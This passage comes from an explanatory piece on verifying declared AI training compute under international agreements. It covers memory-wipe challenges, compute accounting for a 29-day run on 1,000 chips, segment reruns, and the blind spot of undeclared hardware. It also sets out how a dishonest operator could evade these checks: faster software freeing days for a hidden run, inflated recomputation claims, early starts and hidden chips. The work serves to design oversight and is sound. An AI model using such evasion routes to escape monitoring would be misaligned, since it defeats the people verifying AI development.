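where *v* is a position in the set and *p*₁ to *p*ⱼ are the positions that feed into it. The verifier then asks for values at random positions within a short time limit. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing values. With a limit of one millisecond, the test processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, so the design makes each missing value cost at least 65,536.

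samdorey estimates from tests on smaller amounts of memory that wiping one tray of an Nvidia GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. The machine has to fill all its memory at once, because O could otherwise move data to avoid the wipe. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory, but samdorey expects a stripped-down system to leave less than about one gigabyte unwiped.

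A wipe before and after a declared job would stop O from carrying a hidden model from one period to the next. Repeated challenges could also keep chips idle when O has declared them idle. Proving that a busy chip is doing only its permitted job is much harder. *notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches a way to do it, but the cryptography would make the permitted job enormously slower. It is an informal research note, and its author warns of likely errors.

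### A month on 1,000 chips

Suppose O declares 1,000 chips and says that they spent the past month on one training run of 10²⁴ operations. Each chip achieves an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum. Together they manage 4 × 10¹⁷, so the run takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the verifier has a record without gaps for all 1,000 chips over those 29 days, and the record matches the claimed run, the chips had no capacity left for a second job of any size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting, in which the operator shows that its declared work uses up all its computing power.

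To check the record, the verifier could divide the run into 10,000 segments and rerun 60 of them. If 5 percent of the segments were false, the verifier would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The 60 segments contain 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.6 percent of the run. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would take about 42 hours to rerun them.

Totals alone would not be enough, because the calculation depends on the chips' effective speed. If O improved its software and reached 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the declared run would take only 23 days. The remaining six days would allow a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

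An honest operator's totals can also fail to match. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator describes as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A verifier that accepted this explanation without checking would let a dishonest operator hide the same amount of extra computation. Rerunning segments of the training helps because it shows how many operations each one takes.

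The verifier also needs to know that the run did not start early. If O had already done half of it on other machines, the declared chips would have two weeks free, unless the log showed what they were doing each day. The verifier could prevent an early start by issuing a random seed that O must use to set the initial weights.

### Hardware that nobody declared

Now suppose O has another 1,000 chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about. These chips can complete a second run of 10²⁴ operations in the same 29 days. The declared chips' receipts, logs, reruns and memory tests stay the same, because none of them involves the hidden chips. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave preventing undeclared computing power out of scope.

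A chip registry reduces the problem but is incomplete from the start. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Verification can't reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on the missing chips and any exempted ones.

Attestation can therefore confirm a claim about declared hardware, but it cannot show that no other hardware exists. Evidence about hidden hardware has to come from other sources, such as chip factories' production and sales records, satellite images, unexplained demand for power and cooling, inspections of suspected sites, and reports from people who work there.
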